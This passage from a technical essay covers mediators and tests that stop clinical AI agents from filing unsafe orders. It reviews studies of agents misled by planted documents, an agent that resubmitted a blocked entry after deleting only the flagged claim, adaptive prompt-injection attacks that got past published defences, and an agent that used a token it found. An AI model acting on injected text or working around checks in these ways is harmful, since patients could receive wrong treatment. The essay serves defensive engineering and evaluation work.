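| Argument types | Is the dose a number on the hospital's list? | a valid dose for the wrong patient |
| Patient identity | Is this the patient whose chart is open? | an order made after the clinician opened the wrong chart |
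| Current state | Does the latest eGFR meet both limits? | an order for a patient without diabetes |
| Authority | May this clinician prescribe, and did she approve this exact order? | an order she approved without reading |
| Origin | Who or what supplied each value? | a poor choice among permitted values |

Even together, the five tests check only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are each allowed but together produce something the user forbade. For example, an agent could enter a false eGFR of 62 and then order metformin. The paper proposes keeping a record of what the agent has already done and showing the reviewer the consequence of the next step. In this example, the mediator can also check the eGFR's origin and ignore any value that didn't come from the laboratory.

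### Tracking where each value came from

Suppose the hospital extends the assistant to read referral letters and propose a dose. One letter states that the patient takes 850 mg of metformin and that a specialist has approved a new order. The model fills in a form with `dose: 850` and `approved: true`. Both values have the right type, so a format check accepts them, but the letter's writer has no authority to approve an order at this hospital.

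*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that checks the origin of each field in a proposed action. It separates trusted sources, such as the hospital's policies and its list of approvals, from text that an attacker could have written. It also marks the fields that control the action as protected, which here would include the patient, drug, dose and approval. Untrusted text can't determine a protected field unless trusted code has checked a specific value and released it for that field alone.

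The hospital's code could therefore find 850 on its list of permitted doses and release it for the dose field. The code would never release an approval found in a letter, because approvals come only from the approval system. The model may quote the letter in a comment, but any program that later reads the comment must still treat the quotation as untrusted.

CXI also tracks influence, which is harder than tracking copied text. If a letter leads the model to choose metformin from the hospital's own drug list, the letter has influenced the choice even though the word "metformin" came from a trusted source. A letter can also influence whether the model makes a call at all, and it shouldn't be able to trigger an order or a duplicate, even if every field is correct.

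Nobody can yet trace influence through a commercial model from outside, so CXI divides the work for these models. One component reads the letter and can pass on only values of fixed types, and another fills in the protected fields without seeing the letter. The hospital can then show what each component received, but not what happened inside the company's model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier. As Santos-Grueiro describes it, CaMeL uses the user's trusted request to work out the sequence of actions and the flow of data, then runs the resulting program with capabilities that limit where data can go. If a clinician asks whether a patient can start metformin, the program might read the eGFR and propose an order, but a letter read along the way couldn't add a step. CXI instead checks the finished call just before it takes effect, so it can be used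 with an agent that plans as it goes.

Origin tracking takes a lot of work to set up. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and a first review found 18 problems, half of them serious. These included an approval field that accepted ordinary prose. The checks also stop useful work. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, but the agent finished only 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change never received authorisation, and 35 because an authorised change didn't complete the task.

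The original metformin assistant avoids most of this work because the mediator fills in every protected field itself, but the model's advice can still be influenced. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats the integrity of an agent's judgement and the integrity of its data as separate requirements.

### Comparing the actual change with the approved one

A request can pass every check and still change more than anyone approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The application approved that change, and the database reports success, but a trigger in the database (a stored rule that runs automatically) has also added a notification that nobody approved.

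EHRs can have automatic rules too. Suppose the hospital's system stops a patient's existing diabetes drug whenever a doctor orders a new one:

```
approved:  create metformin order, patient 1234567, 500 mg
actual:    create metformin order, patient 1234567, 500 mg
           stop glipizide order,   patient 1234567
```

Checking the request can't reveal the second change, because the request doesn't mention it. EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, compares the two lists before the change becomes permanent. In PostgreSQL it works as follows:

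1. The application, and not the agent, writes down the changes it approves.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the action could change something. If it finds another route, it doesn't start.
3. It runs the action inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open. Triggers on the tables record every write, and EffectMatch makes any delayed triggers run at once.
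4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved list, then commits the transaction if they match and cancels it if they don't.

The comparison has three possible outcomes. A change is *exact* if the complete list of actual changes matches the approved list, and *diverged* if the lists differ. It is *indeterminate* if EffectMatch can't confirm that its list of actual changes is complete. Later steps go ahead only if the result is exact. EffectMatch saves the outcome, so a program that restarts after a crash can't mistake a rejected change for a successful one.

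The comparison is only as reliable as the approved list. If the agent wrote the list from its own request, it would be approving its own work. Someone has to specify the changes expected from each kind of action, including harmless changes such as a new audit log entry, or the system will reject valid orders. Specifying them is manageable for one metformin order but would be a large job for a general assistant.

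Checking the routes adds little processing time, raising the median for an operation with five changes from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Locking is a bigger concern in a hospital, because EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends. If it locked the whole orders table, every ward would have to wait. A hospital would probably need to lock only one patient's rows, which would require a different design.

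An EHR that accepts orders only through FHIR may not let the mediator inspect a change before it becomes permanent. In that case, EffectMatch can only send a tightly restricted request and read the record afterwards. It can detect that the glipizide order has stopped and block the next step, but a clinician has to restore the drug. If the EHR's reply is lost, the mediator mustn't simply resend the order, because the first one may have gone through. Giving each order a unique identifier helps if the EHR recognises repeats.

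### When no rule gives an answer

Some requests don't fit the rule. The patient may have no eGFR on record, two results with the same timestamp but different values, or a result that the laboratory marked as provisional. The EHR may also be unavailable. In these cases, the mediator can refuse the order (fail closed) or escalate the request to a person. It should never allow an order just because no rule forbids it.

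Failing closed, which means refusing any order the mediator is unsure about, is simple and works at any hour, but it blocks some orders that the patient should have. It therefore doesn't fit Fernandez's model, in which software never refuses an admissible action and uncertain cases always go to a person. It still never allows an inadmissible order.

A system that fails closed can block so much that it becomes useless. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols*, describe a clinical gate that admits a model's proposal, sends it for review or quarantines it before building any FHIR transaction. They tested a model of about four billion parameters on 256 invented tasks, each with three kinds of evidence. All 768 outputs failed the format checks, so the gate let nothing into the record, whether harmful or useful. A larger model would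 probably do better, but a hospital should measure how often its own mediator refuses good orders.

Escalation keeps more of the useful work but takes people's time. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases with and without rechecking approvals. Rechecking cut the number of harmful actions that took effect from 15 to 1, but raised the share of proposed actions sent to a person from 11.6% to 32.6%. They wrote the cases themselves and included failures in 27 of them, so a real hospital would probably escalate less often. Even so, clinicians who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them, and the check would then delay work without making it safer.

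The choice should depend on whether a person could resolve the doubt and how hard the action is to undo. For metformin, the mediator should refuse if the eGFR is below 30, but the hospital could relax its strict rule and escalate requests when it is from 30 up to 45, so that a doctor can weigh the risks. If there is no recent eGFR, the mediator should refuse and suggest a blood test, since a reviewer would have no more information than the software. If the EHR is unavailable, the mediator can't check or write anything, so it should refuse and ask the clinician to try again later.

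The refusal should include the reason and the current value. Zheng and colleagues found that agents working from an outdated copy of the data retried a blocked unsafe action 48.2% of the time when told only that the version had changed, but 1.6% of the time when told which condition had failed and its current value. A message such as "Refused: latest eGFR is 27, minimum is 45" gives the assistant little reason to resubmit the order and shows the clinician why the patient can't start the drug.

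## How many errors the checks prevent in trials

A mediator can enforce the metformin rule because the rule concerns a number and a date. Much of what an agent might write in a record is harder to check, such as what a scan showed or whether anyone has told the patient's doctor. The checks therefore help more when more of an agent's mistakes break rules that software can apply. The evidence comes from simulations, the most detailed of which concerns radiology.

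### A simulated radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, on three kinds of paperwork: summarising a finding and recording whether anyone had communicated it, writing the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), and updating the status of a recommended follow-up. All the patients and documents were invented.

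The team prepared 48 scenarios. For 43 of them, it made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter listed the left lung as collapsed, but the department's own report listed the right. None of these statements contained an instruction, so the trial did not test prompt injection.

Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked through all 91 versions under three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 episodes:

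- **Permissions only** meant ordinary system checks on roles, input formats and patient identity.
- **Deterministic rules** added 11 tests. They checked, for instance, that a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination, and that a logged event supported any claim that someone had communicated a finding.
- **Rules plus a model-based checker** added a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, which ran on the institution's own server. It compared each entry that passed the rules with all the documents the agent could open, and looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates and contradictions.

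The safeguards acted before an entry took effect. When they blocked one, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

Agents entered their findings as structured statements, each with a certainty rating from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". An ordinary program could therefore score every saved statement against an answer key that three radiologists had agreed on. An error counted as high-severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as naming the wrong side for a finding that needs treatment.

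### A third fewer serious errors

The table shows the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, averaged over the six agents.

| Safeguards | All episodes (95% confidence interval) | Clean versions | Misleading versions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Rules plus model-based checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

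Both layers together cut the rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The rules alone cut it by 2.8 points, but the evidence for this is weaker because the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. A second statistical model of the same data gave an odds ratio of 0.79 (0.65 to 0.96), so a small benefit is likely. Adding the checker to the rules cut the rate by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3).

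These averages come from an exploratory analysis. Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyse each agent separately, and in those analyses the interval included zero for every agent, because 48 scenarios are too few to measure such a small effect. The averages also cover only these six agents and may not hold for others.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Even with both layers, GLM-5.3's rate was 14.6%, twice that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with permissions only. Claude may have had some advantage because another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, although the radiologists then revised them.

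The error rates also depend on what counts as serious. Many of the errors were omissions, in which the agent finished without asking anyone to resolve an open problem. With permissions only, the rate of serious errors for Gemma-4-31B as an agent is 21.9%, but it falls to 8.3% if an omission counts as medium rather than serious when the agent mentioned the problem.

### Two patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism

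A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and it can kill quickly. In one scenario, a routine CT scan of a patient's aorta unexpectedly showed a central embolism, and the record contained no sign that anyone had told the referring doctor. It also contained a chest X-ray report from the previous day, which described fluid around the lung and noted that someone had passed on that finding by telephone. GLM-5.3 handled the case with both safeguard layers:

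1. The agent read the task's rules and the documents.
2. It tried to save a summary of the CT. The summary correctly listed the embolism as not communicated, but it also listed the fluid as "communicated in person".
3. A rule blocked the summary because the X-ray report belonged to another examination.
4. The agent removed the line about the fluid, filed an urgent request for someone to tell the referring doctor about the embolism, and reported the task complete.

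The blocked summary could have made a reader think the doctor already knew the CT results, which might have delayed treatment. With permissions only, the same agent made a different serious error in this scenario and never filed the request.

The same safeguards failed in another episode. Automated image analysis had flagged a possible central embolism, and the department's own CT report was still a draft. An outside scan from two days earlier had shown no embolism. The agent recorded the embolism as "definitely absent", citing the outside scan and calling the finding a final report. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent then deleted the claim that the report was final and resubmitted the rest. The new entry passed both the rules and the model-based checker, so an embolism was ruled out in the record based on a scan taken before the warning.

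In both episodes, the agent removed only what the rule had flagged. This fixed the summary about the fluid but left the false statement about the embolism. A mediator therefore can't treat an entry as correct just because the agent has fixed what was flagged. Across the trial, 170 episodes had at least one justified block, and 41 of them (24%) still ended with a high-severity error.

### False statements with valid sources

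Under both layers, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended in a serious error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of episodes, whether or not the episode ended in a serious error. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements that agents wrote in these versions, 156 cited the misleading document. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly misjudged the information rather than missed it.

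A rule can confirm that a letter exists, is the current version and concerns the right patient. A letter that names the wrong lung can pass all three checks, and an entry that repeats the mistake is false even though it is well formed and properly cited. The metformin rule has the same weakness when the laboratory files a result under the wrong name.

The trial found no sign that a stronger checker notices more of these statements. When the team repeated the runs of two agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker instead of Gemma-4-31B, the rate of serious errors was 2.1 points higher (interval from 4.3 lower to 8.4 higher). This comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the stronger checker.

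Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and requiring a person to confirm before a task closes. Both seem sensible. If two documents name different sides, a checker can stop the entry and request clarification without determining which is right. The second measure would cover the step at which 55% of the serious errors arose, when the agent reported that it had finished.

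### Most blocks were unnecessary

The scoring program also tested whether each blocked entry would have been an error. This was true of 71 of 196 blocked entries (36%) with rules alone and 191 of 595 (32%) with both layers.

One rule caused about half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only runs. It rejected any claim about status that had no defined test, and most of the claims it wrongly stopped were statements that a task was complete. The rule applies the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A hospital could reduce the number of unnecessary blocks by defining tests for the statements its agents make most often.

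The share of justified blocks also depends on the agent. With rules alone, it was 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73% for Gemma-4-31B. When an agent makes fewer errors, there are fewer for the rules to catch, so false alarms can make up a larger share of the blocks.

Unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce task success, because the agents could revise their entries and try again. They would be a bigger burden in a hospital that sent every blocked entry to a clinician for review, since about two in three of those entries would already be correct.

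### Why airline rules are easier to encode

Rules helped more in a test of an airline customer service agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a standard benchmark for agents that use tools. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations and changes, but the tools carry out any well-formed request. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

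The team added four read-only checks that inspect the database before each change and block the change if it breaks the policy. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Success rose because a forbidden change often spoiled the whole task, while blocking it gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. The estimated chance that the agent would complete a task five times out of five also rose, from 8% to 26%.

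A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the replication used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that the checks would help as much on new ones. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that test, and the interval for the gain nearly reaches zero.

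Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which refused 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage check refused 42, 40 of them wrongly. A check written in ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same request, but that answer can be consistently wrong, so a hospital should audit each rule separately. This design also lets a change go ahead if the check itself crashes, which a hospital should avoid.

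Whether a customer may cancel depends on the fare, the time of booking, any insurance and whether she has already flown part of the trip. The airline's database records all of these. The airline also writes the policy, so a cancellation that satisfies it is correct by definition. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The checked agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs because the check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

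People write radiology reports on a patient's lungs at different times and with different information, and some of the reports conflict. The department has no field that records the true state of the lungs. The metformin rule resembles an airline rule because software can read the eGFR and its date from fields. Whether metformin is the right drug for this patient is a clinical question that software can't settle by reading a field.

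### Guardrails for a simulated health record

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a written policy ordinary code can enforce. They call such code symbolic guardrails, to distinguish it from safeguards that rely on another model's judgement. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for an airline agent and 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant, but only 34 of 57 for an agent that works with medical records. The requirements that code could not enforce were typically ones such as keeping a neutral tone or avoiding unsupported statements.

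The medical tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated health record with 300 tasks and no safety policy. The team therefore had models draft a policy, partly through a standard hazard analysis method, and then built guardrails for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The simulation already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dose units for each drug. Dose unit mistakes can do serious harm, so a hospital that built only the easy rules would leave out some of the most important ones.

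Without the guardrails, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of the ordinary tasks. It also broke at least one in 62% of a separate set of 50 tasks, in which a simulated user tried to talk it into a violation. With the guardrails, both figures were zero by design, because the study counted only violations that the guardrails block. Task success rose from 59% to 67%, which is more informative. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because the agent could see from them which rule it had broken and try something safer.

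A follow-up shows that the zero covers only part of the policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used models to turn more of the same policy into rules, then replayed the recorded runs. The wider rules would have blocked 55.7% of the runs that had already passed through the guardrails. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change the record, often because the agent hadn't restated the patient's details or obtained confirmation first, so a blocked run wasn't necessarily dangerous. The researchers, who work for the vendor Sondera, didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still finish under these rules.

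### Errors planted on purpose

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, also used MedAgentBench but planted the errors herself. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one mistake. A program that applied rules caught 71% of the mistakes. A majority of six language models acting as judges caught 87%, and the program and the judges together caught 97%. They complemented each other because they missed different things:

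| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Order conflicts with the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 70% | 35% |
| Dose or value has the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Order uses the code for a different test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |

The two trials posed different problems, so the 97% figure can't be compared directly with the Charité result, which looks far worse. The mistakes in Ghafouri's trial departed from the task or from a correct record, so a careful comparison could reveal them, whereas in the Charité trial the misleading statement was in the record itself. Ghafouri's judges also reviewed finished runs, so no agent could rewrite a blocked entry and get the error through on a second try.

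Her study can't show how often the rules would stop correct work, because it counted runs as correct only if they had passed those same rules. If 1% of runs contained a mistake, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false alarms.

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. Showing the judges the tool calls and the record's responses helped most. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting misreported values, so a mediator should give its checker the tool calls and responses but not the agent's reasoning.

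### Withholding a doubtful answer

Checks can also apply to answers. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system that answers numerical questions about a table of 532 newborns with brain injury from a lack of oxygen. One agent writes an SQL query, runs it and drafts an answer. Ordinary code then checks, among other things, that the query is read-only, covers the right group of patients and uses the right units. If the draft passes, a model from a different company reviews the query, the result and the answer. The system can then show the answer, send it back for one repair or abstain (give no answer). After a second failure, it always abstains.

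The paper proves a guarantee for this design. Suppose every check is sound, so that a pass means the property it tests really holds. Then

```
Pr(the system shows an answer and a tested property is false) = 0
```

The proof is short, because the system shows an answer only if every check passes. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the checks don't test. For other mistakes, the risk on the first attempt is a product of three probabilities:

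```
Pr(wrong answer shown) = Pr(draft is wrong)
                         × Pr(it passes the checks, if wrong)
                         × Pr(the second model accepts it, if wrong and passed)
```

Dehkalani and colleagues measured only the first of these. On 25 questions, each asked five times, the SQL-writing agent was right in 83 of 125 attempts (66.4%). ChatGPT, which had no database connection and worked from a table pasted into its prompt, was right in 15 (12.0%), so the comparison is weak. The agent got every simple count right but only 30% of the comparisons between groups. Errors on these questions had also led to corrections in the prompt and the answer key, so the agent may do worse on new questions.

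About 34% of the drafts were therefore wrong. If the checks let half of those through and the second model accepted half of the wrong drafts that passed, users would see a wrong answer on about 8% of first attempts. Both fractions are hypothetical, because the team has not yet tested the checks and the abstentions. A full trial would also have to count the correct answers that the system withholds, because a system could avoid showing wrong answers by always abstaining.

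### What each study's rules could express

The studies measured different things, so we can't use their percentages to rank the designs. But the studies do show which facts a rule could check and which errors it couldn't catch.

| Study | What the rules could test | Measured effect | An error that fits the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminovic and colleagues | source, version, report status, logged events | serious errors fell from 19.4% to 16.7% of episodes | repeating a false statement from a genuine letter |
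| Reddy and colleagues | fares, times, insurance and other booking fields | success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | a permitted change that the customer didn't want |
| Hong and colleagues | function inputs, order of steps, confirmations | violations of 23 rules fell from 23% of tasks to none, by design | a dose in the wrong unit |
| Dehkalani and colleagues | query, patient group, arithmetic, units | not yet measured | a clinical misreading that no check covers |

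None of these studies measured patient outcomes in live care, where a clinician might notice a false entry and correct it, or might trust it because it looks complete.

These results also give little evidence of how the checks would perform against a determined attacker. The simulated users in the study by Hong and colleagues relied on persuasion. The Charité team's model-based checker stopped 24 of 25 attacks that followed injected instructions, but these were fixed scripts run on development cases. No attacker in either study saw a refusal and refined a hidden instruction in response.

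*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested rules on tool calls under attack, mostly outside medicine. Across six non-medical fields, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%, and that of indirect attacks from 15.4% to 4.5%. But the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%. Much of that loss came from the read-only set-up, which approved no changes, even legitimate ones such as bookings and emails. A hospital that authorised the changes its agents need would probably lose less useful work, but it would also give attackers more permitted actions to exploit.

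In every attack that still succeeded against *LEANGUARD*, the agent either called no tool or only read data. The success rate of attacks that needed no tool call fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%, because rules on tool calls don't control what the model writes to its user.

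## Testing the barrier before and after it goes live

A hospital has to test its own installation rather than rely on other hospitals' trials, because one wrong firewall rule or one missing laboratory code can undo a good design. The search for forgotten scripts that can file orders without the mediator comes first, because even a mediator that refuses every bad order can't stop the ones that bypass it.

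Tests that file orders should run on a copy of the EHR with invented patients, because on the live system a bad order that got through could reach the pharmacy. Network tests have to run on the live machines as well, since the copy may have different firewall rules.

### List every path to the data

It is better to start from the data and list everything that can log in to it, because a builder who follows the assistant's connections will find only the paths that somebody designed.

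Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, asked healthcare leaders about the scripts and integrations that staff write with AI coding assistants. According to Help Net Security's *Healthcare can’t govern the AI tools it hasn’t found yet*, nearly nine in ten said their security or compliance teams normally check such code before launch if it handles patient data. Seven in ten had still found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security knowing. This can happen despite the checks because reviewers see only the code that someone submits.

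This figure comes from a security vendor, which benefits from alarming results, and it counts an organisation with one forgotten script the same as one with fifty. But the conditions for the problem seem common. Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026) surveyed 151 leaders, of whom 48% said their organisations had used coding assistants to build connections to the EHR and 38% said clinical staff were among the builders. The margin of error is 8 points, and the survey covers only organisations that already use these assistants.

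The hospital can look for unreported tools in several places:

- The EHR, its reporting copies and the laboratory database each have a list of accounts and registered applications. Every entry needs a named owner.
- Shared folders, code stores and scheduled jobs may contain passwords. More than half of the leaders told Paubox that AI-written code had contributed to passwords or keys being left in code.
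- Firewall records can reveal a machine that connects both to a data store and to an AI company's service.

For the metformin assistant, the resulting list might look like this:

```
assistant -> mediator -> EHR            the intended path
report script -> reporting copy         sends rows to a cloud model
pharmacist's dose checker -> EHR        uses her own login
backup server -> EHR database           password is in a shared folder
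```

The hospital should close the second and third paths or move them behind the mediator. No model uses the backup server's path today, but an agent with read access to the shared folder could use the password, much as the PocketOS agent used the token it found.

This search will miss a doctor who exports a spreadsheet and pastes it into a chatbot, because the EHR records only an ordinary export under her name. The hospital has to ask staff whether they do this, and it will get more honest answers if it offers them an approved tool.

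Testing can expose patient data. In the survey, 93% of leaders said real patient information at least sometimes reaches coding assistants while people build, test or debug. Paubox advises a single rule that test work must use synthetic data, enforced in the tools, because staff training alone hasn't kept real data out.

### Try to get out of the network

University Hospital Bonn publishes automated tests along with its isolated chat system. Nowak and colleagues describe what they cover:

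- **Outgoing connections.** The tests send pings and encrypted web requests from inside the containers to public addresses, and expect both to fail.
- **Firewall rules.** The rules on the host must match the expected list exactly. Each exception, such as the one for staff logins, must lead to a fixed address and port.
- **Incoming connections.** The entry proxy must accept only listed sources and refuse the rest.
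- **Attachments.** Each container must be on the expected networks, and the host must expose only the expected ports.
- **Encryption.** Connections must use at least the minimum permitted version of TLS, the standard that encrypts web traffic.
- **Shutdown.** If forbidden outgoing traffic becomes possible, the containers must stop.

The system passed every test. Nowak and colleagues also intend the suite to catch controls that stop working after an update, which is a good reason to automate it.

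Checking the firewall rules and probing the network find different mistakes. Comparing the rules with the expected list will reveal a rule that opens an address the probe didn't try. A probe might reveal a second network card that bypasses the firewall, which the comparison would miss.

Bonn's outgoing tests use public addresses, which suits a chat system with no connection to patient records. For the metformin assistant, the most dangerous route leads to the EHR, so the hospital should add internal targets:

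```
from            to                           expected
model server    public address, port 443     blocked
model server    EHR, port 443                blocked
model server    lookup of an outside name    no answer
application     EHR, port 443                blocked
ward computer   model server, port 8000      blocked
mediator        public address, port 443     blocked
mediator        EHR, port 22                 blocked
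mediator        EHR, port 443                connects
```

The last line is there because a broken probe gives the same results as a working firewall. If the program that sends the test requests has crashed, every forbidden connection will fail and the report will show no problems. Each probe should therefore also run once from a machine where it ought to succeed.

The tester should then leave a working password for a test account on the application's machine and try to log in to the EHR from there. The EHR would accept the password, so only the network can stop the login.

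Somebody also needs to monitor traffic at a point outside the barrier, using equipment that the tested machines don't control. A Cisco case study of an on-premises AI system reports that its inspection tests passed, but acknowledges that it includes no independent capture of outgoing traffic to prove that prompts and responses stayed inside. Tests of default refusal and of deliberate failures were also pending. Such tests are easy to postpone because a system can perform well in a demonstration without them.

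### Send requests with known answers

The next test measures how often the mediator makes the wrong decision. The hospital copies 500 situations from old charts to the test system, without identifying details. Two pharmacists then decide, without seeing the mediator's answers, whether the rule allows a new metformin order in each situation. If the mediator's own code supplied the answer key, any mistake in the code would also be in the key.

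The tester sends these requests directly to the mediator. A good model would rarely propose an order for a patient with an eGFR of 28, so a test through the model would mostly measure the model's behaviour. The mediator has to block even the worst request an altered model could send.

Suppose that 300 of the requests are inadmissible and the mediator refuses them all. The true pass rate may still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

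```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. To get it down to 0.1%, the hospital would need to send about 3,000 inadmissible requests and have the barrier block every one.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and resemble the inadmissible requests the mediator will receive in use. Three hundred copies of one chart would test only one situation. If a request does get through, the hospital should find the fault and fix it, rather than just report a rate of 1 in 300. It should then test with new requests, because the programmer has seen the old ones.

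Suppose the mediator refuses 12 of the 200 admissible requests, or 6%. Most requests in a hospital will be admissible, so this rate would produce many wrong refusals. If 100 of 10,000 requests are inadmissible, the mediator would refuse 6% of the 9,900 admissible ones, which is 594. Even if it also refused all 100 inadmissible requests, clinicians would see about six wrong refusals for every correct one.

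A sample of 200 is also small. The 95% interval around 6% runs from roughly 3% to 10%, which makes a large difference:

| Valid orders refused | Wrong refusals in 10,000 requests | Largest possible share of justified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 297 | 25% |
| 6% | 594 | 14% |
| 10% | 990 | 9% |

In the Charité trial, about a third of blocks were justified, but far more of the proposed entries there contained errors.

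The best response is to read the twelve wrongly refused requests. Ordinary code makes the same mistake every time, so a few causes probably explain them all. For example, nine patients might have had a healthy result reported as "above 60", which the mediator couldn't read as a number, and the other three might have had results under a laboratory code that the search omitted. Fixing those two faults could remove nearly all the wrong refusals.

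### Why the 1% doesn't cover an attacker

The upper bound applies to requests drawn at random, but an attacker can choose requests deliberately. Suppose one inadmissible request in 1,000 has some odd feature that gets it past the check. A test of 300 randomly drawn inadmissible requests would miss the flaw 74% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰ is 0.74. An attacker who found the feature could include it in every request, and all of them would pass.

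Some defences against prompt injection have stopped fixed attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Later work found the same gap in agents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack to 0.0% on every model, but adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on one small model, the defences with the best results on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

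Most of these defences try to recognise malicious text or train the model to resist it. A mediator that checks actions is harder for an attacker to beat, but there is little direct evidence of how much harder. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which compares each tool call with fixed rules. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the agent ran on a weak model, and the researchers tried only one hand-written template for the informed attack. That template did worse than the standard attacks, so it may have been a poor one.

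A failed attack does not necessarily show that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, describes an attempt to break its own defence and others with a program that improves its attacks by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, no attack had any success, so the program had nothing to improve on. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness.

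A hospital can guard against the same mistake by repeating each attack on the test copy with the mediator's checks switched off. If the attack still fails, the model or the attacker's lack of skill stopped it, and the test doesn't show whether the checks work.

A success rate in a test report is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the success rate of hidden instructions rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

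### Test every combination the rule can meet

The kidney rule depends on only two numbers, the eGFR and the age of the result, so the hospital can test every whole-number combination within a set range instead of a sample. An eGFR from 0 to 120 and an age from 0 to 365 days give 121 × 366 = 44,286 combinations. The mediator should admit the 76 × 91 = 6,916 with an eGFR of at least 45 and an age of at most 90 days, and refuse the other 37,370. At 30 milliseconds each, the tests take about 22 minutes. A second programmer should write the code that computes the expected answers.

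If every answer is right, no attacker can find a whole-number value and age in that range that gets past the rule. Rewording an instruction doesn't help either, because the mediator takes the eGFR from the record. *AutoDojo* similarly argues that reworded injections can't get past two defences that track where information came from, as long as the policies are correct.

Real records contain more than two clean numbers, so the hospital also needs a list of awkward cases with an agreed answer for each:

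| Case | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| 62 eighty days ago, 38 yesterday | refuse |
| 44.6, which a screen might round to 45 | refuse |
| latest result marked as an error, previous one 52 and recent | admit |
| two results with the same time, 41 and 58 | refuse or ask a person |
| another patient's identifier added to the request | refuse |
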